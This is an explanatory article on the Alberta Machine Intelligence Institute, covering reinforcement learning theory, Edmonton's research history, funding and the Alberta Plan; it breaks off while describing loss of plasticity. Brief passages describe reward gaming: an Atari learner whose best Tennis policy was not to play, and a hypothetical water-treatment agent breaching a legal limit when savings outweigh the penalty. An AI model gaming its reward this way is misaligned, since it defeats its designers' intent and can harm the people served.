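# The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and Edmonton's reinforcement learning tradition

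## Reinforcement learning and how Edmonton became a centre for it

The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) is a non-profit artificial intelligence institute in Edmonton, the capital of Alberta, Canada. It grew out of the University of Alberta's computing science department and is one of three national AI institutes under the federal Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, alongside Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. AWNA's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work*, a reprint of a July 2026 provincial government release, reports that Amii has more than 500 active researchers and 71 Amii fellows and Canada CIFAR AI chairs. The chairs are research posts under the federal strategy. Amii specialises in reinforcement learning, and its chief scientific adviser, Richard Sutton, shared the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for founding work in that field.

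### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, the learner, called an agent, receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and then receives a reward, which is a single number. Nobody tells it which action would have been the right one. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over the long run.

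An elevator controller is a simple example, and is among those given in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of Sutton's appointment in Edmonton from iCORE, the provincial agency that funded it. The observation might be the position of each car and the buttons people have pressed. The action sends a car somewhere. The reward might be minus one for every second a passenger waits. If a busy tenant moves onto the sixth floor, no engineer has to reprogram the controller, because it will learn that it now gets more reward by keeping a car near that floor. The same agent will behave differently if the reward changes. In an example from *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a hiker rewarded for nearing water will look for a stream, while one rewarded for eating well will learn to cook.

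The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Most agents also keep a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. An action that brings no immediate reward can still lead to a situation of high value, as when a checkers player gives up a piece to reach a stronger position. An agent with good value estimates can act well by looking one step ahead and moving toward the most valuable situation. Much of the difficulty is therefore in getting the estimates right.

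Sutton's best-known contribution is a way of doing this, temporal-difference learning. The agent corrects a prediction by comparing it with the prediction it makes one step later:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in and s′ the one it has just reached. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of their values, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. The step size α sets how far one new example moves the estimate. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one that takes the reward and the new situation into account.

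Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent valued its situation at 5, received a reward of 1, and arrived in a situation it values at 10. Judging by this step, the first situation was worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the error is 10 − 5 = 5. The agent corrects a tenth of the error, which raises the value to 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5. If the same thing happens again, the error is 4.5 and the value rises to 5.95.

The agent has learned something here before knowing the outcome. Sutton (2016), in *AITF Annual Report 2016*, a report to the provincial body that funded his laboratory, explains the advantage with a stock market index. Someone who predicts every day where the index will stand at the end of the month has up to 30 predictions outstanding before the month ends, and someone who predicts every hour has up to 720. A conventional method must store each prediction and wait for the final value before learning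 from it. A temporal-difference learner can correct today's prediction tomorrow, using tomorrow's prediction. This is called bootstrapping, and its drawback is that the later prediction may itself be wrong. Early in training, the agent mostly corrects guesses with other guesses, and accurate values spread backwards only gradually from the places where real rewards arrive.

### The reward hypothesis

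All of this assumes that somebody can write the goal down as a number. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

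Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. Two of the four were at Amii and two at Google DeepMind. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories, since the world is partly random. They then prove that a reward function and a discount reproduce the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

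- Completeness: of any two options, the ranking puts one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: for any three ranked options, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
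- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the front of two histories scales the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends on that step alone.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that a reward function exists, but it may depend on the agent's entire history, in which case no machine with limited memory could compute it. The fifth condition is new and allows the reward to depend only on the latest step. The worth of a history then takes the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the first step t and γ(t)u(h) is the discounted worth of the remainder h. The target in the temporal-difference rule has the same form.

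Some ordinary goals break the conditions. A taxi company might want the most income subject to a cap on average energy use. A lucrative plan that exceeds the cap then ranks below a modest plan that respects it. But if the company follows a very frugal third plan on half of all days, its average energy use may stay under the cap whichever of the first two plans it follows on the other days. In that case, the mixture with the lucrative plan ranks higher. Mixing in the third plan has reversed the ranking of the first two, which violates independence.

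Risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 from a random draw, then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. No reward based only on the latest step can produce that behaviour, because the agent has to remember the first draw. In this case, making the reward depend on the first draw as well fixes the problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found a similarly awkward goal in a world with two situations and two actions, which is to act differently in the two situations, no matter which way round. No reward function that depends only on the current situation and action picks out exactly the two acceptable policies.

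Given the theorem, the reward hypothesis depends on whether every goal worth having meets the five conditions. Bowling and colleagues note the psychological evidence that people choose irrationally, but reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is a fair reply about behaviour, but it is a weaker defence of the completeness condition, since a person may sincerely have no ranking of justice against mercy. It is also weaker for hard constraints, which engineers often write into specifications. The hypothesis looks safest as a working assumption that covers many tasks.

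### How the group formed

In 2000 the Alberta government set aside a $500 million endowment for science and engineering research. According to the regional development agency Edmonton Global, one of the endowment's early programmes was a competition to set up research groups in promising fields. The institute grew out of this competition in 2002 as the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning, and it did not initially focus on reinforcement learning. Its founding researchers were Randy Goebel, Russ Greiner, Rob Holte and Jonathan Schaeffer. In the announcement *Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning*, Greiner (2002) names bioinformatics and interactive entertainment as the first areas of work and says that the centre is recruiting at essentially every level. By 2006, according to *Alberta Ingenuity Centre For Machine Learning (AICML)* by the awards body ASTech, the centre's products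 included software for finding brain tumours in MRI scans and a commercial poker game.

Sutton arrived in August 2003. He had taken his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Andrew Barto, with whom he wrote the field's standard textbook, and had since worked at GTE and AT&T. The chair was well funded for the time. iCORE gave $600,000 a year for five years, and the university added about $540,000 a year, within a total budget of $6.75 million. The planned team was ten graduate students, two postdoctoral fellows and a few staff. Sutton has said he came for "the people, the position and the politics". By politics he meant his unease with the United States under George W. Bush, where most interest in AI was military.

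He was also seriously ill. Melanoma had spread to his brain and other organs some years earlier, and it had come back in 2003. He told his first class that he might not be there to finish the course, according to the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*. In the same piece, Schaeffer recalls the appointment as something of a gamble. Doctors in Edmonton last saw the tumours in 2004.

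Reinforcement learning was also a risky field to enter. Marc Bellemare, who came from Montreal for a doctorate in 2007, told Hemmadi (2025), in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*, that people then knew it as "the discipline that doesn't work". By that time about 30 people in Edmonton were working on it, which made the laboratory one of the few places where a student could work alongside others in the field. The laboratory grew to 74 members in 2017, 46 of them graduate students. Its parent centre renamed itself the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in November 2016 and, according to Amii's *Origin Story*, launched as a not-for-profit in downtown Edmonton in 2017.

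For years, graduates had few places to work in the field. Some became software engineers, and one went home to Winnipeg to run a fire-safety company. Others joined DeepMind, then a little-known London start-up. David Silver, whose doctorate Sutton had supervised, led its reinforcement learning work. Volodymyr Mnih, who had taken a master's degree in Alberta, joined after studying neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, and Bellemare followed in 2013. DeepMind combined reinforcement learning from Alberta with neural networks from Toronto to build its Atari-playing system and then AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Silver and Aja Huang, AlphaGo's two main authors, had both trained in Edmonton. These ties later brought DeepMind to the city, where it had an office from 2017 to 2023.

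### What the game programs did and how

Amii's timeline, *A History of Reinforcement Learning at Amii*, presents checkers, Atari, poker and prosthetic limbs as a single line of progress. All are real Edmonton achievements, but only some used reinforcement learning. Amii's 2016 renaming announcement was more precise, listing reinforcement learning alongside algorithmic game theory, data science and health informatics.

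Checkers is the clearest mismatch with reinforcement learning. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and produced a strategy that never loses. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Working backwards, the team's program built a database of the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, starting with one piece on the board, then two, and so on. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until each relevant line of play reached that database, examining about 10¹⁴ positions. Solving 19 openings was enough, because the rest were duplicates or could not change the answer. The project began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was too hard for the computers of the time, and resumed in 2001, when a computation that had once taken seven years took a month.

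"Checkers Is Solved" describes the result as "almost completely reliant on search". The method looks up exact outcomes and learns nothing from reward, which is hard to reconcile with Amii's claim, in its timeline, that the result helped solve the problem of delayed reward in reinforcement learning. The project was also not Sutton's, although the Edmonton magazine Edify suggests it was by crediting his team with a contribution to beating checkers. It started 14 years before he arrived, and he is not among the paper's eight authors. Checkers does belong to the history of learning from self-play, but because of Arthur Samuel's program of the 1950s.

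The Atari suite, by contrast, belongs to reinforcement learning. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues describe software they built to turn Atari 2600 console games into a common test. The agent sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and receives the change in score as its reward. To measure general ability, the group tuned its learners on five games and tested them on 50 others, chosen at random from those that qualified. The learners used SARSA(λ), a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of actions as well as situations. Each learner played 5,000 training games and then 500 more with learning switched off.

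The learners' results were modest. They beat simple baselines, such as random play or holding one button down, in 40 of the 55 games. In *Tennis* the best policy was not to play, which lost no points. Two search methods did better than every learner and baseline in 49 of the 55 games, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Asterix* the stronger one scored 290,700, against 987 for the best learner. But the search methods could run a perfect copy of the game ahead of time and took around 15 seconds over each decision, whereas the learners had only their experience.

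The suite mattered more than those first scores because it gave the field a shared and obviously difficult target. In a February 2015 paper, DeepMind reported human-level play on it, using a system that combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks and had no game-specific knowledge. Four alumni of Sutton's laboratory co-wrote the paper. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that as the suite became popular, researchers came to evaluate their agents in many different ways, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

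In poker, Michael Bowling's group relied on regret minimization. Poker hides information, so the right move depends on what the opponent probably holds. A player has to judge this from the opponent's bets, which depend in turn on what the opponent thinks about the player. Counterfactual regret minimization handles this by repeatedly playing a strategy against itself. At each decision point, it adds up how much better each alternative action would have done. This total is the action's regret, and the algorithm shifts its play toward the actions with the highest regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

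Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, applied CFR+, a faster variant of regret minimization, to the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, which has just under 10¹⁴ decision points. The computation ran for 68 days on 4,800 processors. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per game from the resulting program, Cepheus. Sutton (2017), in *AITF Annual Report 2017*, writes that a lifetime of playing 24 hours a day would not be enough to tell Cepheus from perfect play. Regret minimization, like reinforcement learning, improves by repetition, but Cepheus had the full rules of the game and did not need to learn from experience how the world responds.

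With unlimited bets, the same game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to solve in advance. DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) therefore computes its strategy as it plays. It tracks how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given its own play so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. Whenever it must act, it uses regret minimization to solve a small game that reaches a few moves ahead, with a neural network estimating the value of the positions beyond that point. It then makes its move and discards the solution.

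This network is a learned value function, the part of DeepStack closest to Sutton's tradition, but it did not learn from rewards won in play. The group generated 10 million random situations from late in the game, solved each one, and trained the network to reproduce the answers. They trained a second network for earlier situations on a million examples, using the first to supply the values at the horizon, which somewhat resembles bootstrapping. They also proved that the strategy's weakness stays below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's error, T is the number of rounds of regret minimization, and k₁ and k₂ are constants of the game. However, to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, so the guarantee no longer holds.

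In November and December 2016, 33 professional poker players from 17 countries played 44,852 games against DeepStack. DeepStack won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per game, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 games asked of them, and only the top three won prize money, so some of the others may not have been trying very hard. The 11 who finished are the better sample, and DeepStack beat them by an estimated average of 394 thousandths. Its lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

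### Learning on a prosthetic arm

Patrick Pilarski applies temporal-difference learning to artificial limbs. His group bought a Modular Prosthetic Limb for $700,000, one of two of that version in the world, and used it to run Horde, an architecture in which a large number of small learners work in parallel. Each learner makes its own prediction about a signal, such as the load on a given joint over the next second, and that signal takes the place of the usual reward. Sutton reported in 2016 that the arm learned 18,000 such predictions and adjusted them in real time as its surroundings changed, including while Pilarski shook its hand.

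A prosthetic limb that predicts its wearer's movements could spare that person a lot of laborious switching between joints and grips, but the demonstration tested prediction on a laboratory arm and did not measure whether an amputee could do more with it. Amii's timeline describes adaptive prostheses as already transforming their users' lives, which the demonstration's 18,000 predictions do not establish.

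### The Turing Award

In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, which carries a $1 million prize, for developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning. Much of this work is older than the Edmonton laboratory. The two began collaborating in Massachusetts in 1978, started publishing their main papers in the 1980s, and published their textbook in 1998. ACM (2025) calls temporal-difference learning their most important contribution. It also cites policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly toward higher reward, the use of neural networks to represent what an agent has learned, and agent designs that learn about their environment and then use that knowledge to plan. Earlier theory generally assumed that the agent knows how its environment behaves and what it rewards. Barto and Sutton's framework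 allows both to be unknown, and ACM says this is why reinforcement learning is so widely applicable, from AlphaGo to the second phase of ChatGPT's training, in which human feedback supplies the reward. Specific reinforcement learning algorithms also now provide the best explanation of many findings about the brain's dopamine system.

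## How Amii is funded and what it does for companies and governments

Governments provide more than half of Amii's income. At first they paid for research, but many recent grants are for advising companies, training workers and teaching the public about AI. Sums below are in Canadian dollars unless marked US$.

### Money from Alberta

Alberta put about $100 million into Amii and its predecessor between 2002 and July 2026, when it committed another $50 million over five years. The ministries of Technology and Innovation and of Advanced Education are each contributing $15 million, Assisted Living and Social Services $10 million, and Primary and Preventative Health Services and Education and Childcare $5 million each. The new commitment averages $10 million a year, more than twice the average of the previous 24 years.

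In return, the province expects better public services and health care, a workforce prepared for AI, and more Alberta companies using it, according to the Government of Alberta's news release. The health minister hopes for earlier detection of disease and less paperwork. Cole (2026) noted in *Alberta to invest $50 million into Amii over five years* that the province had not explained what the applications would look like. The province also has not announced how much will go to basic research.

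The province also wants to keep the intellectual property it funds in Alberta. It complains that Canadian startups move abroad and take their people and patents with them, so a new Alberta Intellectual Property Office is meant to ensure that companies own, protect and commercialize this property in the province. This can work for patents and software, but it can do little about published methods such as temporal-difference learning, which anyone may use and which DeepMind used in London.

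### Federal money

The federal government launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in 2017 with $125 million over five years. The money went to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to establish the three national institutes and recruit research chairs across the country (CIFAR, 2022). Only part of the money reached Edmonton.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, oversees the strategy. ISED's overview, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, lists $443.8 million for the second phase, from 2021 to 2031, and a further $174 million announced in late 2024. Most of this money is shared too. Of the $443.8 million, CIFAR received $208 million for chairs, training and research programmes, and the three institutes received $60 million for work with companies, up to $20 million each. The 2024 money included another $24 million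 for the three institutes.

Amii's own share appears in the federal register of grants and contributions, which lists these agreements with the institute:

- ISED is providing $28 million from 2022 to March 2027 to help businesses, hospitals and public agencies adopt or develop AI. The agreement ISED first signed was for $20 million. The extra $8 million equals a third of the $24 million added in 2024.
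- A second agreement with ISED provides $19.7 million from 2025 to 2029 for a computing cluster that researchers and industry can use.
- Employment and Social Development Canada's *AI Pathways* agreement provides $9.1 million from 2025 to 2028 to train energy workers. Amii gives the figure as $10.4 million and expects to train nearly 6,000 people.
- Prairies Economic Development Canada is providing $3.1 million from 2024 to 2027 to help small and medium-sized Alberta firms adopt AI.
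- National Research Council Canada's *Machine Learning Project Validation for Canadian Businesses* provided $225,000 for 2025–26, so that Amii's scientists could assess whether companies' proposed projects were feasible.

Together these come to about $60 million. Only the computing cluster is mainly for research.

In June 2026 the government replaced the strategy with a broader one, AI for All. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports that the new strategy will fund roughly 70 more research chairs and spend $130 million on commercializing research, including support for founders who build startups on research ideas. All three institutes will share the chairs and the commercialization money. Another $50 million is for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body separate from Amii.

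ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), which covers the period to March 2025, has the best available figure for Amii's overall income. Amii received 47% of its revenue from non-federal sources, just short of its 50% target, compared with 53% at Mila and 52% at Vector. Amii's non-federal sources include the province as well as companies and service fees, so the private share is below 47%, but the evaluation does not report it separately.

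Some private support comes from AI companies. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave Amii $5 million for student training, and Anthropic gave it $1 million in credits for running Anthropic's models in industrial prototypes. Such credits also bring the donor future customers.

### Work with companies

Amii's scientists coach companies and judge whether machine learning suits their problem. Students and graduates then work on the problem inside the company, and a residency programme places AI graduates with smaller industrial firms. In its release on the provincial grant, Amii says it has helped 786 companies and 318 startups under Alberta's first technology strategy.

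Amii recently trained 15 startups, most of them in health technology, with money from the CAN Health Network and BoxOne Ventures. Amii (2026) describes a year of mentoring by its machine learning scientists, sessions with specialists and eight student placements, which it values at $10,000 per company. Amii fellow Ross Mitchell also worked on an open-source program that writes up doctors' notes. Hundreds of emergency physicians in Alberta are piloting it, and Amii reports that it lets them see up to 20% more patients per shift, a best-case figure that doesn't show what a typical doctor gains.

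For 2024–25, Amii reported that 100% of its partners had new or improved products, services or processes. ISED's own survey of those partners found more modest results, even though companies that had benefited were probably more likely to reply. Only 67 of 334 partners responded. Of those, 32 reported developing at least one new AI solution, 27 less manual work, nine lower costs, seven more revenue, and two more profit.

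The institutes mostly help with early work such as proofs of concept, so low profits don't show that they have failed. But low profits do matter for Alberta's hopes of earning money from intellectual property. Across all three institutes, 26% of the companies that replied had created intellectual property and 6% had licensed any. Some partners wanted more help with the later stages of bringing a product to market, and small firms asked for more training and services than the institutes could supply.

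A new Venture Scientist Fund is meant to help turn research into companies. The investment firm Inovia Capital is working with the three institutes to raise US$100 million and back at least 55 startups. The fund is national and open to startups from any of the institutes, so Amii has no fixed share.

### The literacy programme

Amii also leads the National AI Literacy Initiative, which BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative* puts at $13 million. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* shows why the federal government would want such an initiative. It cites a survey that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries in AI training and literacy, and reports that only 24% of Canadians have had any AI training.

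The initiative was due to start on September 21, 2026, with free online courses for three groups. Amii (2026) describes a three-hour course for students entering college or university, training for schoolteachers, and a plain-language course for everyone else, scheduled for December 4. Amii hopes to reach 50,000 educators by 2031. The government aims to reach one million students.

The programme builds on earlier courses. Academica's *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute receives $5M from Google to expand AI training* reports that Google.org gave the money to bring AI lessons into existing degrees at 25 institutions and reach 125,000 students. The group has since grown to 61 institutions. Amii has also distributed more than 184,000 learning kits for schools and trained more than 6,600 teachers.

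In an earlier announcement, Amii said it had trained over 250,000 learners. By July 2026 it was counting 1.2 million people "impacted", and by September 1.3 million "reached". Reaching someone may involve much less than training them. The 900,000 students Amii describes as "represented" in its consortium are those enrolled at member institutions, whether or not they have taken a lesson.

These numbers don't measure what people learned. Cole (2026), in *Q&A*, asked Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, what would make an average Canadian AI literate. Linke had no specific metric and spoke of giving people "agency", meaning the ability to make their own decisions about the technology. That is a reasonable aim, but without a test before and after the course, it will be hard to tell whether the $13 million achieved it.

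### DeepMind's Edmonton office

DeepMind opened its first overseas office in Edmonton in July 2017, led by Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. The office grew from 10 people to 27. Sutton's group worked on the fundamentals of reinforcement learning, and Bowling's worked on systems that could master more kinds of games. The London office handled the larger applications that needed enormous computing power, but staff in Edmonton had more computing power than a university could offer, and colleagues who were already trained.

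The office kept some people in the city and brought others back. Finbarr Timbers, who grew up in Edmonton, was applying for jobs in Silicon Valley when the office opened and joined as one of its first research engineers. Brian Tanner, the former student who had gone home to Winnipeg to run a fire-safety company, sold it and returned to Edmonton.

It was less successful at changing DeepMind's priorities. Sutton told Hemmadi that he could not persuade senior leaders to focus on systems that keep learning. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Tanner drafted a proposal to study how much language models might gain from reinforcement learning, but the project never began. Reinforcement learning has since become central to how leading laboratories train language models. In January 2023, as Google was cutting 12,000 jobs, DeepMind closed the office. It told staff that the building was the reason,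 because its other sites were in existing Google offices.

DeepMind offered researchers and engineers jobs elsewhere in Canada or in Britain, but almost all of the former staff were still in Edmonton in September 2025. The Seattle investment fund Flying Fish had held advice sessions at Amii for about a dozen of them who were considering startups. Amii and the university hired others and created 20 faculty posts to apply AI to areas such as health and energy, with Bowling playing a key role. Sony set up a small research group with several more. Sutton divided his time between the university, Amii and the startup Keen Technologies, and co-founded the non-profit Openmind Research Institute.

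Tanner, Alex Kearney and two colleagues founded Artificial Agency in March 2023. Its software for game developers lets characters hold unscripted conversations and lets a "game director" alter the game in response to what players do. By September 2025 the company had 25 employees, nearly as many as the DeepMind office at its peak, and had raised US$16 million. Two of the four founders had left by then, one to join DeepMind in Montreal.

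### RL Core and water treatment

RL Core Technologies is the clearest case of Edmonton's reinforcement learning reaching industry. Martha White, a professor at the university, founded it with Adam White and Alden Christianson, who had both worked at DeepMind's Edmonton office. Amii's timeline dates the company to 2018, but Hemmadi dates it to October 2023 and describes it as an extension of work the Whites had been doing at Amii before DeepMind left. The 2018 date probably refers to that work.

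The company's software works alongside human operators, making the continuous adjustments that keep a plant running. It is meant to reduce power and chemical use and make filters and other equipment last longer. Controlling a water filter, for example, can be set up as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent would observe sensor readings such as flow, cloudiness and the pressure across the filter, which rises as dirt builds up. Its actions would change the pump speed, the chemical dose or the time of the next cleaning. The reward could be the negative of what the plant spends on power, chemicals and wear, with a large penalty for poor water quality.

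These costs are hard to balance because they arrive at different times. Cleaning the filter now uses power and stops production, but it lowers operating costs for the next few hours. Waiting saves money now but may shorten the filter's life. A value function lets the agent weigh immediate costs against later ones, and continued learning lets it adapt when the river turns muddy in spring. Water quality is harder to handle because a legal limit is a constraint, and an agent that is only penalized for exceeding it might sometimes do so when the savings outweigh the penalty. A sensible design would therefore keep fixed safety limits outside the agent's control.

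Hemmadi reports that the technology saves clients money, but neither Hemmadi nor Amii gives measured savings. A useful figure would compare the same plant with and without the controller over a year, since water conditions change with the seasons. There is some commercial evidence, as RL Core has raised US$5.79 million, and by June 2026 Amii reported that the company was expanding into pulp and paper, mining and other industries in Saskatchewan, British Columbia, Arizona and Tennessee. Amii also sees a use in remote and Indigenous communities, where plants struggle to recruit specialists and the software could keep the plants running safely between an operator's visits.

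### Safety research

Amii does little publicly visible research on AI safety. The main example is CIPHER, a system for detecting foreign disinformation campaigns, in which software searches for threats at scale and people check the results. Amii fellow Matt Taylor works on it with James Benoit, who holds a CIFAR postdoctoral fellowship in AI safety at Amii. CIPHER is part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which CIFAR runs, and has attracted early-stage investment to turn it into a product.

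This safety work protects people from deception by other people. It does not address whether a capable agent might pursue its reward in ways its designers never intended, which is the safety problem closest to Edmonton's specialty. The theorem by Bowling and colleagues on the reward hypothesis is relevant to that problem because it establishes which goals a reward can express, but it does not provide a safeguard when an agent's reward is wrong. ISED also counts 14 to 25 projects a year across all three institutes on AI's effects on society, a much broader category than safety.

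### Has public money kept talent and companies in Alberta?

The federal evaluation is the most detailed attempt to assess the spending, but it is only partly independent, because ISED's audit branch wrote it and ISED oversees the programme. Of the 72 research chairs who answered the evaluation's survey, 61% had considered a post abroad, and 42% believed their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. This is some evidence that the chairs help keep people in Canada. However, the survey did not include researchers who had turned down a chair and left, and those it did include had an interest in the programme's survival.

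However, Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. ISED attributes the fall to faster growth elsewhere, and Canada might have done worse without the strategy. The evaluation acknowledges that the strategy's effect is hard to separate from that of many other federal programmes.

Edmonton's history suggests that research money alone was not enough to keep researchers there. Alberta funded the laboratory from its early years, yet David Silver, Volodymyr Mnih and Marc Bellemare all went to London to do the work that made reinforcement learning famous, because there were few jobs in Edmonton. When DeepMind closed its Edmonton office in 2023, most of its staff stayed. By then they could find work at the university, at Amii or at a startup, and investors were looking for them. Family and friends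 must have mattered too. Still, public money had paid for much of the research community that attracted DeepMind, and it helped pay for the jobs that remained after DeepMind left.

The case is weaker for companies. ISED found that many Canadian AI firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad, and that 62% of venture capital in Canada in 2022–23 was foreign. Artificial Agency and RL Core have both raised money from Flying Fish in Seattle. Both are less than four years old, too young to show whether a successful Edmonton AI company will stay in Alberta once a larger foreign company wants to buy it.

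## The Alberta Plan and the attempt to build agents that keep learning

A few months before DeepMind closed its Edmonton office, the three people who led the office set out the research they wanted to do next in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022). The plan describes a five-to-ten-year programme for building agents that learn throughout their lives. With most AI systems, engineers train a neural network on a large body of data, fix its weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned), and then release it. In continual learning, the weights keep changing while the system is in use.

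### Why the plan rejects a separate training phase

One reason is what Sutton called the bitter lesson in a 2019 essay. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods that improve with more computing power, chiefly search and learning, have eventually beaten methods that depend on knowledge researchers build in. In computer vision, for example, researchers used to program systems to look for edges, but networks that learned their own way of processing images did better. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton says people keep building in knowledge because it is satisfying and helps in the short term, but progress then levels off. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, that the lesson describes one period of history and need not hold for the next 70 years.

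The other reason is the big world hypothesis, which Sutton's former student Khurram Javed wrote up as a paper. It holds that the world is always far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents' minds. An agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. A new employee, for example, can't learn in advance what a particular client likes. The world also changes, as Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* points out, so even a good approximation goes out of date.

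### The agent and the twelve steps

The Alberta Plan makes four commitments. Its agent learns from ordinary experience, meaning its own observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets or human labels. The agent runs the same algorithms at every moment, so it has no training phase. Its methods must improve in proportion to computing power. Its environment may include other agents, including people whose abilities it could extend, such as someone wearing a prosthetic arm.

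The basic design has four parts: perception, policies, value functions and a world model. Perception condenses the agent's past experience into a state, which summarizes its present situation. The policies and value functions are the usual ones in reinforcement learning, except that the agent can have several of each. The world model predicts what an action will lead to. The agent has to choose actions quickly, so it plans in the background. It uses the world model to predict the results of different actions, evaluates them with its value functions, and adjusts its policies accordingly. Until it finishes planning, it can choose actions that give it more time, as a chess player might make a safe move while working out a better one.

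The twelve steps fall into three groups, although the plan expects researchers to take them out of order:

- Steps 1 to 6 develop learning without a world model. They start with predicting a number from fixed inputs. Later steps add the discovery of new features (useful combinations of inputs), predictions about a stream of experience, and the choice of actions. The last two deal with tasks that never end, in which the agent maximizes its average reward per step.
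- Steps 7 and 9 develop planning, including how to choose which imagined situations deserve computing time.
- Steps 8, 10, 11 and 12 put the parts together into prototypes. Step 8 predicts only one step ahead, step 10 adds courses of action that last many steps, and step 11 is the complete design, called Oak. In step 12, an agent helps a person or another agent to think and decide better.

### Step 1: a separate step size for every weight

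The first step is deliberately simple. A learner receives several numbers and has to predict another one, while the relationship between them slowly changes. Its prediction y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. When it sees the right answer y*, it corrects each weight:

w_i ← w_i + α_i(y* − y)x̃_i

Here w_i is the weight on input i, and y* − y is the error. The learner computes x̃_i by subtracting input i's recent average from the input and dividing by its recent standard deviation. The step size α_i sets how far the weight moves. Conventional methods often use one step size, chosen by an expert, for all the weights. In the Alberta Plan, the learner has to find a separate step size for each weight.

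Suppose the error is 2 and there are two inputs, both equal to 1. With step sizes of 0.5 and 0.01, the first weight moves by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 and the second by 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02. The error falls to 0.98, and the knowledge stored in the second weight barely changes. If both step sizes were 0.5, both weights would move by 1. The learner would then fit this example perfectly but would overwrite the knowledge stored in the second weight.

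The hard part is deciding which weights should change quickly. One of the plan's starting points is IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992. It raises a weight's step size when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction, a sign that the weight is lagging behind a real change. It lowers the step size when the corrections cancel out, which suggests noise.

### Loss of plasticity

Step 2 moves on to networks that build their own features, the area where Edmonton's researchers have their strongest evidence. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed that standard neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old knowledge.

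Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures and was scored on 200 others. It then moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and some did worse.

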